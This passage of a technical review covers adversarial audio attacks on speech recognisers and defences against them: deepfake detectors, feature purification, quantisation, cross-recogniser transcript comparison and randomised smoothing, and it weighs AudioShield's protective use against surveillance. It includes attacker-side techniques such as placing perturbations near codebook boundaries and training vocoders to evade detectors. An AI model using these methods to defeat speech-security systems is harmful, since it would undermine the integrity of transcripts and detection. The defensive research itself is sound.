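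Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, passed real and fake recordings through seven codecs and measured detection errors. One detector, trained with codec copies as examples of fakes, had an equal error rate of 1.01% on one dataset's original recordings, but an average of 51.2% after codec compression, which is no better than guessing. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that at low bitrates two codecs, DAC and EnCodec, mainly caused genuine speech to be mistaken for fake. Speech enhancement has a similar effect. One detector tested in *AUDDT* (2025) labelled 82% of enhanced real recordings fake.

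The remedy for these false alarms makes detectors less useful for protecting speech recognisers. Cuccovillo and colleagues recommend passing natural speech through the same vocoders as the fakes and labelling it natural. Abdullah and colleagues trained a detector to give each recording and its compressed copy similar features, which cut the average error rate under neural codecs from 28.7% to 12.8%. A detector that learns to treat resynthesised real speech as real should also accept an adversarial example made with a feature vocoder.

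A detector for recognisers would therefore need different labels, with plain vocoder copies marked as harmless and attacked copies as harmful. It would have to detect the effect of δ, which is harder than detecting the vocoder. The attacker could respond by adding the detector to the search. *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (Cui, Salvi and colleagues, 2026) also showed that developers can train a vocoder itself to evade detectors.

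### Cleaning the features

Purifiers such as AudioPure work on the waveform. A feature-space purifier would encode the incoming recording, move its features towards those of ordinary speech, and pass them to a recogniser or a vocoder. Encoding and decoding the recording without moving its features may achieve little, because changes that the features can represent tend to survive both steps.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) gives some reason for optimism about using vocoders as a defence. The researchers put a WaveGAN vocoder in front of a recogniser and attacked the two together, and the output still differed greatly from the attacker's chosen phrase. However, the attack was targeted and used added noise, and a recogniser can miss the attacker's phrase and still get the words wrong.

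Quantisation goes further by rounding each feature vector to a codebook entry. In speaker-verification tests by Chen and colleagues, it was much better at detecting attacks than at repairing the audio. The attack had raised the equal error rate to 90.6%. The best version of FunCodec lowered it only to 51%, while DAC lowered it to 29.3%, or to 15.8% when the attacker had half the budget.

Rounding may not remove a feature perturbation. Suppose a quantiser rounds numbers to the nearest integer and the attacker adds 0.1 to each. If the original values are spread evenly between integers, 90% of them still round to the same integer and 10% move up to the next one. The average change is still 0.1, but the average squared change rises tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1. Rounding therefore helps only if clean features lie close to the codebook entries, or if the recogniser tolerates a few large errors better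 than many small ones. An attacker who knows the codebook can also concentrate the allowed perturbation on values near a rounding boundary, and would do better with a search suited to quantisers, such as the one by Prescott and colleagues.

The alternative is to re-estimate each frame from clean speech, for example by averaging its nearest neighbours, as kNN-VC does. This removes directions that real speech lacks, and kNN-VC left the words in clean recordings mostly intact. To make a frame resemble a different sound, the attacker has to push it past the midpoint between the two sounds. If unrelated frames of norm r lie about r apart, that takes a change of about r/2, and a budget of ρ = 0.1 is enough to change 20 frames by that much in ten seconds of speech.

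Twenty frames last only 0.4 seconds in total, but they could fall in 20 different words. The features of similar sounds, such as [b] and [p], are also much closer together than those of unrelated frames, so the attacker could alter more frames. And the purifier has to encode the finished audio, whose features may differ from the originals by more than δ.

Jin and colleagues tested this kind of purification and two simpler defences against AudioShield. Local smoothing replaces each audio sample with the average of a neighbourhood of three to seven samples. Downsampling reduces the sampling rate to 14,000, 12,000 or 10,000 samples per second, then restores it. The table shows the percentage of recordings that stayed protected (a CER of at least 50%).

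| Countermeasure | Google | Amazon | iFlytek | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 78% | 80% | 81% |
| Local smoothing | 89.9–91% | 89–91% | 75% | 80–82% |
| Downsampling | 89–90% | 90–91% | 75–82% | 77–86% |

Neither countermeasure reduced protection by more than six points, and both increased it by 11 to 13 points on Amazon's service. The processing itself may have caused errors there, but the table doesn't show whether it did, because Jin and colleagues report no results for clean speech after the same processing.

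Jin and colleagues then gave the eavesdropper AudioShield's own encoder and decoder. The eavesdropper re-encoded the protected speech, then decoded the latents unchanged, smoothed, or with random noise added. The WER was 101% to 106%, and people could no longer understand the speech. Jin and colleagues suggest that the encoder cannot represent their adversarial audio accurately.

That is a poor result for latent-space purification, but the tests cover only three simple repairs with one model, VITS. None of the repairs used a network trained to recover clean speech. They also did not exploit the fact that AudioShield draws δ from a small prepared set, which is its main weakness against purification. An eavesdropper with the software could estimate δ and train a purifier to remove it. The feature-vocoder attack computes a new δ for each recording, so a purifier would have to learn what such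 perturbations have in common.

Bai and colleagues trained a purifier on attacked speech for speaker verification. Their network predicts what noise to add to a recording, and it is trained to make both the clean and attacked versions match the original speaker. The purifier raised the error rate on genuine recordings only from 1.25% to 1.75%. For speech recognition, a similar network could train on pairs of clean recordings and feature-vocoder examples, with the correct transcript as the target instead of the speaker's identity. It would need the same hard-to-produce examples as adversarial training, but a service could use it without retraining the recogniser.

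### Comparing transcripts

A service can look for inconsistent transcripts instead of repairing a recording. Jin and colleagues tested a detector that compares the transcript of a recording's opening with the start of the full transcript. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.49 on AudioShield when the opening was a quarter of the recording, 0.74 when it was half and 0.88 when it was three quarters.

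They conclude that AudioShield resists this detector, and its scores were indeed slightly lower than those of the three noise-based methods. But a score of 0.88 means the detector worked fairly well. With a weaker perturbation, the highest score fell to 0.74.

A service could also run two recognisers with different inputs and training, such as Whisper and HuBERT, and flag recordings that they transcribe differently. Żelasko and colleagues found limited transfer between DeepSpeech and a Transformer recogniser, which suggests that an attack on one would often fail against the other. The feature-vocoder attack weakens this argument, but the check could still work when both recognisers are wrong, because their transcripts may differ.

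Liao and colleagues reported a WER of 75.4% for Whisper-small and 39.8% for HuBERT on the same recordings. By the triangle inequality for edits, the two models' transcripts must differ by at least 35.6 edits per 100 spoken words on average. On clean speech, if HuBERT's WER is close to Whisper-small's 4.75%, the transcripts differ by at most about 10 edits per 100 words. Setting a threshold for disagreement between these values might catch many of the adversarial examples.

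For HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, the same calculation guarantees a difference of only 2.3 edits, although the real difference may be much larger. Transfer tests by Olivier and colleagues suggest that similar pretraining makes identical errors more likely, so at least one recogniser in the group should be trained differently.

Comparing transcripts from different recognisers can expose an attack, but it cannot recover the words when every recogniser gets many of them wrong. It also raises false alarms on difficult recordings. Good systems have an error rate of 25.5% on dinner-party speech, so two transcripts of the same unaltered recording could differ by as many as 51 edits per 100 words. A threshold that suits audiobooks would therefore flag ordinary conversation.

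The strongest argument for this defence is that an informed attacker must make all the recognisers return nearly the same wrong transcript to avoid raising an alarm. That is close to a targeted attack on several models at once, which is much harder than causing unrelated errors in each. Small changes are the exception. If an attack removes only the word "not" from every transcript, the meaning is reversed but the transcripts still match.

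### Guarantees in a feature space

The recogniser could also apply randomised smoothing to the features, adding the noise after it encodes the recording. Olivier and Raj's guarantee would then cover every recording whose features lie within a distance R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p) of the original's, where p is again the probability that a noisy version's transcript stays close to a given sentence.

The size of the feature space makes R very small. Let the recording have T frames of D numbers, let every frame have norm r, and let ν be the typical norm of the noise on one frame divided by r. Since σ = νr/√D and ‖E(x)‖ = r√T,

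R / ‖E(x)‖ = Φ⁻¹(p) · ν / √(T · D)

For ten seconds of WavLM features, T · D is 512,000, and with p = 99% the ratio is 0.0033ν. To cover a change of ρ = 0.1, the noise would have to be about 31 times as strong as the features, which would leave nothing to recognise. Noise a tenth as strong as the features would cover a change of only 0.03%. A much more compact representation, with 1,000 numbers for the same ten seconds, would reduce the noise needed for ρ = 0.1 to about 1.4 times the strength of the features, which is much less extreme but still too much for ordinary speech features.

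The guarantee would also cover the wrong distance, because the defender has to encode the finished audio again. It holds if the features of the adversarial audio, E(x′), are close to those of the original, E(x), and the attack's budget does not ensure this. A different generator could produce a recording that sounds the same but has features outside the guarantee's radius.

A given radius in feature space does not correspond to a fixed amount of audible change. Some changes within it may be inaudible, while others of the same size turn one consonant into another. A very large radius would be harmful because the recogniser would have to return the same transcript for "bat" and "mat". The radius should stay below the smallest change that alters a word for listeners, and that limit probably differs between sounds.

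Jin and colleagues' theorem for AudioShield does not supply this link, since it covers only changes to audio samples. A more useful certificate would combine a proof about the recogniser with listening tests on recordings from the edge of the radius, including some found by searching for the most audible changes. The proof would cover every change within the radius, but the claim that people hear the same words throughout would remain statistical, because the listening tests would cover only a sample.

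### Callers who want recognisers to fail

A recogniser that withstands changes in speech features would help people who depend on captions, but it would also transcribe the speech of callers who use AudioShield to avoid surveillance. When Jin and colleagues reported the weakness to the four companies, they asked that any fix take this protective use into account. The companies thanked them for the report.

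A company probably could not make a speech recogniser resist these attacks in public meetings without also making it resist them in intercepted calls, since the same model may transcribe both. Agencies could also use vocoder detectors to single out protected calls. More resistant recognisers would also weaken audio CAPTCHAs, because a recogniser that resists their perturbations can solve them.

This is a reason to tell users that such protection may be temporary, but it does little to justify leaving recognisers vulnerable. Anyone who wants to corrupt a transcript can exploit the same weakness, and callers cannot know when an eavesdropper has adopted a stronger model. End-to-end encryption protects a call in transit without relying on a recogniser's mistakes, though it does not help if the eavesdropper controls one of the devices.
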